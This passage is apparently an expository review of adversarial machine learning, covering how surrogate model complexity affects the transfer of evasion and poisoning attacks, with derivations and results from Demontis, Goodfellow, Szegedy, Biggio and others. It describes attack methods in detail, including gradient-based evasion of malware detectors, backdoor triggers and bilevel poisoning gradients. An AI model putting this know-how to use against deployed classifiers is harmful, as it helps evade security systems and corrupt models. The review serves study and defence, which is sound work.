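# How surrogate model complexity affects the transfer of evasion and poisoning attacks

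## Surrogate models, evasion and poisoning

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that an attacker trains or obtains as a stand-in for a target model, which the attacker wants to mislead but cannot inspect. The attacker builds an attack on the surrogate and then tries it on the target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Many companies keep their models secret, but secrecy gives little protection against attacks that transfer. Attacks transfer better from some surrogates than from others. Researchers disagree about why, and much of the disagreement concerns the surrogate's complexity, roughly its freedom to fit its training data.

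### Classifiers and input gradients

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a file, to a class. Many of the experiments on transfer use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A linear classifier that separates 8s from 9s multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a score, f(x) = w·x + b. A positive score means 8 and a negative score means 9. The learning algorithm measures mistakes with a loss, a number that grows as the score moves towards the wrong side, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training examples.

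An attacker can use the same loss with the weights held fixed, by calculating how it changes when one pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. The rates of change for all 784 pixels form the input gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how fast it rises. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), the study at the centre of the debate over complexity, uses the loss −y·f(x) for evasion, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If 8 is the positive class, the input gradient of a linear classifier at any 8 is −w.

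### Evasion

An evasion attack makes a small change to an input at test time so that the trained model misclassifies it. To make the linear classifier label an 8 as a 9, the attacker moves the image along −w. Pixels with positive weights, such as those in the lower left of the 8's bottom loop, become fainter, and pixels with negative weights become brighter. The perturbation budget ε caps the total change. If the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the score drops by ε times the length of w, and any 8 whose score was lower than that is classified as a 9, although a person may still see an 8.

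Small changes to each pixel can fool a classifier because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel change by at most ε. If the image has n pixels and a linear model's weights have average size m, the attacker can shift the model's score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε is fixed. Their fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the input gradient. At ε = 0.25, a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A deep neural network, which stacks many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits at the same ε. A change of a quarter of the full pixel range is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues observe that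 people read such images without difficulty.

When a model's gradient changes from input to input, attackers usually take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it cut the error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

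### Poisoning

A poisoning attack tampers with the training data instead. Attackers commonly have the chance to do this, because organisations often gather training examples from sources that outsiders can add to, such as the web repositories and decoy machines that collect malware samples. In their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning attacks by the damage the attacker wants to cause.

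Availability poisoning aims to raise the model's error on most inputs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide margin between two classes. They trained it on 100 images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They then copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and altered its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the trained model's loss on 500 separate images. In the runs shown in the paper, this one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Those runs make the attack look somewhat stronger than it was on average. When they averaged over many random training sets, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes explicit for the same experiment, an attacker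 needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach that error.

Poisoning attacks are harder to compute than evasion attacks, because each change to the poisoned image also changes the model that training produces. The attacker has to solve a nested optimisation problem, choosing the poisoned point that maximises the loss on clean data when the learner's weights minimise the loss on the training data with that point included.

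Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker might add training images that cause a face-recognition system to accept one photograph of a particular person. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that falls between targeted and availability poisoning, because it targeted a whole class rather than individual inputs. The aim was to make a classifier label 8s as 3s, with no preference about the other digits. With less than 4% poisoned points, the attack raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

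A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker adds some 8s to the training set, each with a small white square in one corner and the label 9. The model learns to associate the square strongly with that label. It still classifies ordinary 8s correctly, so it passes routine accuracy tests, but it outputs 9 when the attacker presents an 8 with the square.

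### What the attacker knows, and the steps of a surrogate attack

Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Their black-box attacker knows only the features (that the inputs are pixels, for example) and cannot query the target. Many other studies allow queries, so the attacker can train a surrogate to imitate the target's answers.

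Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) carried out the whole procedure in an early experiment on malicious PDF files, reported in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (first published in 2013). They assumed an attacker between these two positions, who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data.

1. The attacker gathers data. Biggio and colleagues took 100 files, a fifth of the number on which the target had trained, and labelled them with the target's own answers.
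2. The attacker trains the surrogate, here a classifier of the same type as the target.
3. The attacker builds the attack on the surrogate. Each feature counted how often a keyword occurred in the file, and the algorithm followed the surrogate's gradient to lower the file's "malicious" score. It could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file.
4. The attacker applies the result to the target.

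An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker using the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often. Biggio and colleagues also found that training the surrogate on the true labels worked about as well as training it on the labels the target assigned, because the target classified nearly all the files correctly.

The last two steps are different in a poisoning attack. The attacker optimises the poisoned points by retraining the surrogate, adds them to the target's training set, and sees the effect only after the target has trained on them.

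### Complexity, regularisation and variance

Model complexity is a learning algorithm's capacity to fit its training data. Adding units to a network or weakening a model's regularization penalty increases this capacity. Too much capacity leads to overfitting, where the model fits chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues saw mild overfitting when they enlarged the layers of a digit-recognition network from 240 to 1,600 units and its test error rose from 0.94% to 1.14%.

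Regularisation holds complexity down by adding a penalty to the training objective, typically λ times the sum of the squared weights. The larger λ is, the more a large weight costs, and the simpler the resulting model. (SVMs use a parameter C that works the other way round, so that a large C means a weak penalty.) Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained the same linear digit classifier under three penalties:

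| Penalty λ | Training error | Test error | Average distortion that made it misclassify every training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |

The strong penalty lowered the classifier's accuracy, but direct attacks on it needed more than twice the distortion. Both effects follow from smaller weights. A linear model's weights determine its input gradient, so shrinking them reduces the effect of each unit of perturbation.

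A strong penalty also makes the model change less when it is retrained on fresh data, which matters when choosing a surrogate. Suppose a model has one input and one weight, and the true relation is y = w₀x plus random noise of variance σ². If S is the sum of the squared inputs, training with penalty λ gives a weight whose variance across noisy samples is σ²S/(S + λ)². With no penalty, this equals σ²/S. With λ = S, it falls to a quarter of that, but the weight is on average only half of w₀. The penalty pulls the weight towards zero whatever the sample contains, whereas a weakly penalised model fits more of the noise in its sample and so varies more.

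Demontis and colleagues measure this with the loss variance, which is how much the loss at a given point varies when the surrogate is retrained on new samples from the same source. An attacker who increases the surrogate's loss relies on the target's loss also being high at the same points, and a peak in the surrogate's loss that disappears on retraining probably came from the particular training sample.

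Smoothness and gradient alignment often go together with complexity but are distinct from it. A model is smoother the less its input gradient changes between neighbouring inputs. Gradient alignment, which some papers call gradient similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's input gradients. It equals 1 when the surrogate's best direction of attack is also the target's, and 0 when a small step along the surrogate's gradient does not change the target's loss.

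### The first observations of transfer

The idea of using substitute data first appeared in work on poisoning. In their 2012 paper on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training set. They acknowledged that this was generally unrealistic and, citing 2008 work by Nelson and colleagues, noted that a real attacker could use a surrogate set from the same distribution. The PDF experiment then showed that a small surrogate set was enough for evasion. Its SVM surrogates all used C = 100, which meant weak regularization, so they matched the target's labels closely. Biggio and colleagues varied the complexity of the targets but did not try a simpler surrogate.

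Szegedy and colleagues found that evasion attacks transfer between neural networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and perturbed test images until one network misclassified all of them. A network with the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of these images. When they scaled the perturbations up from 0.062 to 0.1, this rose to 43%, while random noise of the larger size caused under 3% error.

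The same paper compares linear surrogates trained with different penalties, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of a surrogate's simplicity from that of the perturbation's size. Perturbed images from the simplest classifier, which had the strongest penalty, caused error rates of 48.1%, 47% and 34.4% on three neural networks, against 2%, 3.9% and 2.7% for images from the one with the weakest penalty. The images from the simplest classifier also carried more than twice the distortion, and the experiment with the two halves shows how much distortion alone can raise error rates. Szegedy and colleagues did not claim to explain why the examples transferred.

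Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, and that linear classifiers trained on different samples for the same task arrive at similar weights, so a perturbation direction that harms one also harms the others. To test this, they gave two shallow models perturbed digits that a deep network had misclassified. Among the digits that each shallow model also misclassified, the linear one chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the strongly non-linear one only 54.3%. This explains why attacks transfer but gives an attacker little help in choosing a surrogate. According to a later set of lecture slides, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an attacker who trains a model on their own data "relies somewhat on luck".

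Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the finding across learning algorithms. When they perturbed digits using logistic regression, a linear model, as the surrogate, an SVM misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. Deep networks were the most resistant targets, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate's algorithm. They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues came closest to giving advice on surrogates by naming deep networks and logistic regression as suitable. However, those two are near opposite ends of the range of complexity, and the paper does not explain why both should work.

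There was even less evidence on availability poisoning. Muñoz-González and colleagues found in 2017 that poisoned points transferred among a few very simple models. Demontis and colleagues called this only a preliminary investigation when they studied which surrogate to choose.

Researchers disagree about how surrogate complexity affects transfer. Demontis and colleagues concluded that an attacker should use a simple, strongly regularised surrogate for evasion, and one whose regularisation matches the target's for poisoning. According to a rival account, transfer depends on how smooth the surrogate is and how well its gradients align with the target's, and simplicity is a poor guide to either. Other researchers doubt that any general rule about complexity holds for realistic targets.

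## The case for simple surrogates in evasion attacks

Demontis and colleagues argue for simple surrogates in evasion attacks with a short derivation and experiments on handwritten digits and Android malware. According to the derivation, a transferred attack depends on the direction of the surrogate's input gradient and the size of the target's. The derivation gives no reason to expect a better direction from a simple surrogate, so only the experiments support that part of the case.

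### The attack

The attacker starts from an input x with label y and looks for a nearby x′ that maximises the surrogate's loss, −y·f(x′). The distance between x and x′ may not exceed the perturbation budget ε, and every feature must stay within its natural range, which is 0 to 1 for a pixel. The attacker searches with projected gradient ascent, the usual multi-step attack, which moves the input back within these limits whenever it breaks one. At each step, a line search of up to 20 trials picks the step length that raises the loss most. The attack stops when the loss has almost stopped rising or after 1,000 rounds, though most searches need only about a hundred.

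The loss of a non-linear surrogate can have several local maxima, and a search that starts from x may stop at a low one. For such surrogates, Demontis and colleagues also run a search that starts from a random input of the opposite class, projected into the allowed region.

The attack keeps raising the loss until it uses up its budget or the search ends, even if a smaller change would already fool the surrogate. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. The resulting example lies just across the surrogate's boundary, so a target with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. A fixed budget also avoids the unequal distortions that spoiled Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues would otherwise have had the same problem. For one digit they show, fooling a strongly regularised linear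 SVM took a change of length 1.7, while fooling a weakly regularised one took 0.45.

### The transfer bound

Let g be the target's input gradient at x, and ĝ the surrogate's. If the attacker adds a small change δ to x, the target's loss rises by approximately δ·g. This approximation treats the loss as linear near x.

The attacker cannot see g, and chooses δ to raise the surrogate's loss, which under the same approximation rises by δ·ĝ. Among all changes of length ε or less, the best one points straight along the surrogate's gradient:

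δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Here ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ. Putting this δ into the target's slope gives the damage the transferred attack does:

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · (ĝ·g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · R · S

S is the length of the target's gradient, and R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between g and ĝ. R is at most 1, so the increase cannot exceed ε·S. An attacker with full knowledge of the target reaches this bound because their surrogate is the target, which makes R equal to 1.

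Suppose a target with two features has gradient (3, 4), so S = 5, and the attack budget is 0.5. A white-box attack raises the loss by 2.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) produces the change (0.4, 0.3), which raises the target's loss by 0.4·3 + 0.3·4 = 2.4, with an alignment of 0.96. A surrogate with gradient (5, 0) puts the whole budget on the first feature and raises the target's loss by 1.5, with an alignment of 0.6.

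Replacing (4, 3) with (40, 30) or (0.4, 0.3) leaves the result at 2.4, because the attacker divides by the length of ĝ. A strong penalty shrinks a surrogate's gradients, but under the bound their smaller size does not weaken the attack.

The formula also implies that, for a linear target, a transferred attack with budget ε does as much damage as a white-box attack with budget ε·R, provided no feature hits the end of its range. When the alignment R is 0.5, for example, the transferred attack is only as damaging as a white-box attack with half the budget.

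The analysis above measures the change by its Euclidean length. If the budget instead caps the change to each feature separately, the best change is the one made by the fast gradient sign method. If it caps the sum of the changes, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest gradient entry. Under either cap, the cosine is only a rough guide to how well an attack transfers. With a cap of 0.5 on the sum, attacks computed on either surrogate in the example change the first feature and raise the target's loss by 1.5, although the surrogates' cosines are 0.96 and 0.6. A white-box attack raises the loss by 2.0.

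### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

Demontis and colleagues turn this analysis into metrics that they average over many inputs. S, the size of the target's input gradient, measures how vulnerable the target is to anyone. R, the alignment, measures how much of that vulnerability a given surrogate can exploit. They add V, the loss variance, which belongs to the surrogate alone:

V(x, y) = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

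Here ℓ is the surrogate's loss at the point, and E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples from the same source.

V does not appear in the bound. It comes from a separate argument about where the attacker's search ends. The bound treats the surrogate's loss as linear, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum. But a complex surrogate's loss has local maxima, and the search may stop at one close to x. If that maximum results from the particular training sample, the target probably lacks it. A simple surrogate has a smoother loss, so the search continues to a region where most models trained for the task have a high loss.

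This argument cannot apply to linear surrogates. The loss −y(w·x + b) is linear in x, so gradient ascent under these constraints always reaches the best available point. If a linear surrogate transfers better than a complex one, the whole difference must come from the direction of the attack.

V also depends on the scale of the surrogate's scores. Doubling every score quadruples V, but the search still ends at the same point. A strong penalty usually shrinks the scores, so V can fall for reasons unrelated to transfer. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing V or S across learning algorithms, but the scale problem can also arise within one algorithm. A low V is therefore weaker evidence than a high R.

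### The experiment on digits

The digit experiment used MNIST images of 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, Demontis and colleagues trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones with their true labels, then attacked 1,000 test images.

Every learning algorithm was trained at a complex and a simple setting, chosen to keep accuracy similar. Without an attack, all the targets had error rates between 1% and 3%. Three of the algorithms produce linear classifiers: the linear SVM, logistic regression, and the ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the weights. The RBF SVM scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, so its boundary can curve. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units. The sixth algorithm, the random forest, takes a vote among 30 decision trees. It has no usable gradient and served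 only as a target.

The table shows the average error of all twelve targets when the attacker had the full surrogate training set. Each cell gives the error for the complex surrogate, then for the simple one.

| Surrogate | Complex setting | Simple setting | Targets' error at ε = 1 | Targets' error at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 | C = 0.01 | 12% → 23% | 22% → 69% |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 | 14% → 18% | 31% → 51% |
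| Ridge classifier | penalty 1 | penalty 10 | 12% → 16% | 21% → 43% |
| RBF SVM | C = 100 | C = 1 | 19% → 22% | 57% → 68% |
| Neural network | no weight decay | weight decay 0.01 | 19% → 21% | 56% → 66% |

The simple version of each surrogate produced attacks that transferred better in every row of the table. At ε = 5, most attacks succeeded whichever surrogate the attacker used, and the gaps narrowed. The simple surrogates kept their advantage when the attacker had only a fifth of the data.

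For each algorithm, Demontis and colleagues counted how many of the ten repetitions showed better transfer from the simple surrogate, and ran a two-sided binomial test at ε = 1. If neither surrogate had an advantage, the probability of one transferring better in all ten repetitions would be about 0.002, and in nine or more about 0.02. All five p-values were below 0.01, so the simple surrogate must have transferred better every time. The test measures how consistent a difference is, not how large it is. For neural networks at ε = 1, the difference was two percentage points. The repetitions were also different splits of one collection of digits, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

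The advantage was largest for the linear models, where bumps in the loss cannot explain it. When the target was a complex linear SVM, attacks at ε = 2 raised its error to 80% with the simple SVM as the surrogate. The complex SVM surrogate raised it to only 27%, even though it had the same C as the target and was trained on data from the same source.

The gradient alignments account for this. On average, two simple SVMs trained on different samples had an alignment of 0.88, and two complex ones had 0.14. If each model's gradient combines a part shared by all models for the task with a part specific to its training sample, and the specific parts are unrelated, the alignment between two models is the product of their alignments with the shared part. The measured averages then imply an alignment with the shared part of 0.94 for a simple SVM and 0.37 for a complex one, which predicts 0.35 for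 a mixed pair. Demontis and colleagues measured 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which model was the surrogate. On this account, the attacker cannot imitate the specific part of the target's gradient, and the specific part of the surrogate's gradient wastes some of the perturbation budget. Strong regularisation removes much of that part from the surrogate. Attackers often average the gradients of several surrogates for a similar benefit, and Demontis and colleagues present one strongly regularised surrogate as a substitute that needs less computation.

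Their published figures also allow a direct check of the bound. If it holds, the error of the complex linear SVM should depend only on ε·R, whatever the surrogate and whatever the budget:

| Surrogate | R | ε | ε·R | Error of the complex linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex linear SVM | 0.14 | 2 | 0.28 | 27% |
| Simple linear SVM | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Complex ridge classifier | 0.12 | 5 | 0.60 | 71% |
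| Simple neural network | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Simple linear SVM | 0.32 | 2 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Complex linear SVM | 0.14 | 5 | 0.70 | 83% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 96% |

The error rises steadily with ε·R, and different kinds of surrogates fall on the same curve. This relationship holds almost as well when the target is the unregularised neural network. An attack with ε = 5 using a simple ridge surrogate with alignment R = 0.40 has the same ε·R as a white-box attack with ε = 2, and the two attacks caused errors of 92% and 90%, respectively.

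Demontis and colleagues measured the correlation between R and the ratio of black-box error to white-box error at ε = 1 across all 100 pairs of differentiable surrogates and targets. The Pearson coefficient was 0.91, and Kendall's coefficient, which compares only the rankings, was 0.72. R also correlated with the similarity between the surrogate's perturbation and the one a white-box attacker would compute, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.99. R is quick to calculate because it requires no attack. But it does require the target's gradients, so a black-box attacker cannot use it to pick a surrogate and can choose a strongly regularised one instead.

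The rule is of little help in choosing an algorithm. At ε = 2, the simple ridge classifier transferred worse than the unregularised neural network, with errors of 43% and 56% respectively. The experiment also tested only two settings per algorithm, so it does not show whether an even stronger penalty would help or harm transfer. A penalty strong enough to ruin the surrogate's accuracy would presumably harm it.

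### Why simple targets are harder to attack

Simplicity has a different effect in the target, where a strong penalty usually shrinks both the weights and S, the gradient size in the bound. In their 2019 conference slides, Demontis and colleagues give a gradient size of 0.16 for the complex RBF SVM and 0.08 for the simple one.

White-box attacks on the digits at ε = 1 raised the error of the complex linear SVM to 96% and that of the simple one to 19%. For the neural networks, error rose to 31% for the complex model and 21% for the simple one. The simple model also had lower error under attack for the other three algorithms, and all these differences were significant at the 1% level. A simple target therefore limits every attacker, however good the surrogate. Against the simple linear SVM, no surrogate produced more than 14% error at ε = 1.

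S depends on the scale of a classifier's scores, so it can mislead as a measure of vulnerability. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes S ten times larger without changing any decision. An attack on a linear classifier succeeds when ε·R·S exceeds the score's distance from zero, so a penalty makes the model more robust only if it shrinks the gradient by a larger factor than the scores, as it did in these experiments. Because of this dependence on scale, S is also no use for comparing algorithms. The complex logistic regression had the largest input gradients of all the models, but the complex ridge classifier was easier to attack.

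Demontis and colleagues advise defenders to prefer simpler, more strongly regularised models that still perform well on the original task. Such models are somewhat less able to fit the data, but they reduce the maximum damage an attack can do.

### The experiment on Android malware

The second dataset, DREBIN, contains about 120,000 legitimate Android applications and 5,000 malicious ones. An application counts as malicious if at least five of ten virus scanners flagged it. Roughly a million binary features describe each application, such as whether it requests a certain permission or has a suspicious web address in its code. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 features that best separated the two classes, trained the surrogates and targets on 30,000 samples, and attacked 1,000 malicious applications.

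As in the PDF experiment, the attacker could only add features, here with a budget of 30 per application. The measure of success was the evasion rate, the share of malware that a target classified as legitimate when set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate applications. Most settings matched the digit experiment, but the networks were larger, with 200 hidden units.

The next table again gives the result for the complex surrogate first and the simple one second. The last column covers only one target, the complex linear SVM.

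| Surrogate | All targets, 10 added features | All targets, 30 added features | Complex linear SVM, 10 added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 24% → 34% | 43% → 62% | 83% → 65% |
| Logistic regression | 31% → 35% | 53% → 64% | 84% → 83% |
| Ridge classifier | 18% → 28% | 25% → 44% | 43% → 65% |
| RBF SVM | 24% → 34% | 51% → 62% | 69% → 63% |
| Neural network | 35% → 35% | 58% → 62% | 85% → 68% |

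Simple surrogates again did better on average across all targets. With 30 added features, their advantage was significant for every algorithm, though the p-values of 0.02 for logistic regression and the neural networks mean that the simple surrogate did worse in one repetition in ten.

Demontis and colleagues conclude that the malware results confirm the digit results, but the results against the complex linear SVM support that conclusion less well. Against that target, complex surrogates did clearly better than simple ones for linear SVMs and neural networks, and slightly better for RBF SVMs. The alignments for linear SVMs are consistent with this, since the complex target had an alignment of 0.22 with a complex surrogate and 0.13 with a simple one. On malware, complex SVMs appear to share something that strong regularisation removes, which does not fit the picture of a single shared direction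 plus noise. A simple surrogate still makes sense for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, but an attacker who knows that the target is a weakly regularised SVM might do better to match it.

Alignment also predicted success less well on malware than on digits. Its correlation with the ratio of black-box to white-box evasion was 0.69 on malware, at five added features, compared with 0.91 on digits. One likely reason is that an attacker who may change only a few features needs the surrogate and target to agree on the most important ones, whereas the cosine averages over all features. The ban on removing features weakens the link further, because the attacker can use only the part of the gradient that favours additions.

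### Random forests

Random forests were easy to evade on digits but hard to evade on malware. On digits, they misclassified between 43% and 54% of the images at ε = 1 whatever the surrogate, which is about as bad as guessing between two classes. No other kind of target was as easy to evade with that budget. On malware, no surrogate evaded a forest more than 15% of the time, even with 30 added features.

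Demontis and colleagues found the reason by inspecting the trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, which the training algorithm picks from values that occur in the data. For a pixel that is nearly always black in one class, the threshold can be very close to black. One node labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack evaded this test by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack with a Euclidean budget changes almost every pixel slightly, so it very probably crosses some threshold on each path through each tree. The malware attack changes only a few features, so it seldom affects enough trees to change the vote.

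The forests' sharp loss of accuracy on digits is therefore weak evidence about which surrogate is best. But it raises all the averages in the digit table, because two of the twelve targets were forests with errors near 50% at the smaller budgets.

### Shared adversarial directions

The experiments don't explain why models trained on different samples should share any vulnerable direction. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that models in some classes must share one even when their training samples differ. They call a direction adversarial for a classifier at a point if moving far enough along it from that point changes the classifier's decision, with no limit on the distance.

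Charles and colleagues' basic result applies to training data that a linear classifier can separate without error. Among all separating classifiers, the SVM, with weights w*, has the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. They show that moving a training point along w*, in the direction opposite its label, eventually fools every linear classifier that separates the data, whatever its training method.

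The proof uses the standard fact that an SVM's weight vector w* is a weighted sum of the training points, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Any other separating classifier with weights w, constant b and margin γ satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ for every training point. Multiplying these inequalities by αᵢ and adding them up gives w·w* ≥ γ·Σαᵢ, which is positive. So moving along w* always moves the other classifier's score in the intended direction.

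If both weight vectors have length 1, the sum Σαᵢ equals 1 divided by the SVM's margin, so the alignment between the SVM and any other separating classifier is at least the other classifier's margin divided by the SVM's. This favours a simple surrogate, at least among linear models, because a penalty on the weights selects the separating classifier with the widest margin. Two arbitrary separating classifiers have no such guarantee, and Charles and colleagues give an example in which the natural attack on each one fails on the other. Even with the SVM as the surrogate, the guarantee can be very weak. If the target's margin is a hundredth of the SVM's, the alignment may be as low as 0.01, and the attacker would then need an enormous budget.

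Another theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of n points each. With high probability, one direction is adversarial for both classifiers on a large part of both samples. That part shrinks as the classifiers' weights grow. For n = 5,900, the sample size in the digit experiment, the theorem gives no guarantee once the product of the largest weight length and the largest input length exceeds about 32. Strong regularisation keeps this product small.

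Charles and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged. If the output weights are all non-negative, the inputs that the network labels −1 form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If such a network also classifies the training data correctly, an attacker can move any −1 input out of this region by shifting it far enough in the direction from any −1 training example to any +1 training example. The same direction works against every such network.

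The same direction also works against linear classifiers, because their regions are convex too. But Charles and colleagues construct a dataset on which the SVM's direction does not fool a network. They suggest that attacks built on more complex models are more likely to transfer, which is nearly the opposite of Demontis and colleagues' advice.

Their experiment supported the same conclusion. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random MNIST images covering all ten digits, and capped the change to each pixel at values from 0.01 to 0.40. Images perturbed against one model fooled others of the same type. Images perturbed against the networks also fooled the SVMs more often than random noise did, but images perturbed against the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

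Demontis and colleagues got quite different results. At ε = 2, images built on their simple linear SVM caused 68% error in the unregularised network, while images built on another unregularised network caused 60%. Several differences between the studies could be responsible. Charles and colleagues compared two algorithms and did not vary the SVM's penalty, so their SVMs may have been poor surrogates for the same reason that the complex linear SVMs were. They also used ten classes instead of two, a different kind of budget and a different network. The disagreement at least suggests that a linear surrogate's success against neural networks depends on the task and the network.

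### Where the linear argument breaks down

The bound assumes that the target's gradient at x describes the target's loss all the way to x′. This is exactly true for linear targets, and Demontis and colleagues point out that it remains roughly true for larger perturbations when strong regularisation keeps the curvature low. If the target is highly curved, its gradient may change direction before the attack reaches x′, so later studies added curvature to the bound.

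A random forest's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of its trees, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The bound would therefore predict no damage, but the forests misclassified about half of the perturbed digits.

Large image classifiers are a harder test. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, compared the input gradients of large networks trained to recognise 1,000 classes and found them almost orthogonal to one another. Attacks that aimed only to cause some error still transferred between these networks, although an alignment near zero should mean almost no transfer. Demontis and colleagues cite this work as earlier support for their alignment metric, but the near-zero cosines fit poorly with that.

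Attacks may transfer even when the surrogate's gradient is poorly aligned with the target's. At an alignment of 0.05, a transferred attack is equivalent to a white-box attack with a twentieth of the budget, which is enough if the target network is so sensitive that a white-box attack succeeds with that budget. But then the bound offers little help in choosing a surrogate, because every candidate would have a cosine near zero and the choice would depend on small differences between them. Attacks on deep networks also take many steps, so the final perturbation can point in a quite different direction from the gradient at x.

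None of the models in the evasion experiments of Demontis and colleagues came near this regime. Their digit networks had roughly 42,000 weights, and their linear classifiers had 785. The networks they called complex were also small, but had no weight decay. They used two tasks with two classes each and left tasks with more classes for future work.

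## The case for matching the target's complexity in poisoning attacks

The advice changes for availability poisoning, where Demontis and colleagues recommend a surrogate with about the same level of regularisation as the target. In their conference slides, they say more flatly that the best surrogate has the same complexity as the target. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for simple surrogates in evasion. The rule held well for support vector machines, but when the attacker could add many poisoned points, two simple linear surrogates did best against both simple and complex linear targets.

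### A problem on two levels

Demontis and colleagues write the nested problem that a poisoning attacker faces as follows:

maximise over x_c: L(D_val, w*)

where w* minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ (x_c, y_c), w)

In the inner problem, the learner trains as usual on the clean set D_tr plus one poisoned point, with features x_c and label y_c, to find the weights w* that minimise its objective ℒ, which includes the regularisation penalty. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses x_c to maximise the retrained model's loss L, summed over a separate set of clean examples, D_val, that the attacker holds. The label y_c stays fixed during the search.

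In a black-box attack, both datasets come from the attacker's own sample and the learner in the inner problem is the surrogate.

If x_c had only one or two features, the attacker could try many positions and retrain after each. A digit image has 784 features, so the attacker needs a gradient to find the best direction to move all the pixels at once.

### The gradient through the retrained model

The poisoned point affects the clean loss mainly through the weights, because moving the point changes the trained weights and the new weights change the loss. The chain rule separates these steps:

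∇ₓL (total) = ∇ₓL (weights fixed) + (∂w/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇_w L

The first term on the right is the effect of moving the poisoned point while the weights stay the same. It is zero for a linear model, whose predictions depend on the training data only through the weights. It can be non-zero for an RBF SVM because the SVM compares each new input with stored training points, and the poisoned point may be one of them.

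The hard part is ∂w/∂x_c, the change in the trained weights when the poisoned point moves. Most learning algorithms have no formula for the weights as a function of one training point. Implicit differentiation gets round this with a fact about the minimum: at the trained weights, the slope of the training objective is zero, so ∇_w ℒ = 0. If the attacker moves the point slightly and the learner retrains, the weights settle at a new minimum, where the slope is zero again. The change in slope that comes from moving the point must therefore cancel the change that comes from the shift in the weights:

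∇ₓ∇_w ℒ + (∂w/∂x_c)ᵀ ∇²_w ℒ = 0

Solving this for ∂w/∂x_c and putting the result into the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient:

∇ₓL (total) = ∇ₓL (weights fixed) − (∇ₓ∇_w ℒ)(∇²_w ℒ)⁻¹ ∇_w L

The second term has three factors:

- ∇_w L is the change in the clean loss when each weight changes. It identifies the weights that the attacker would most like to move.
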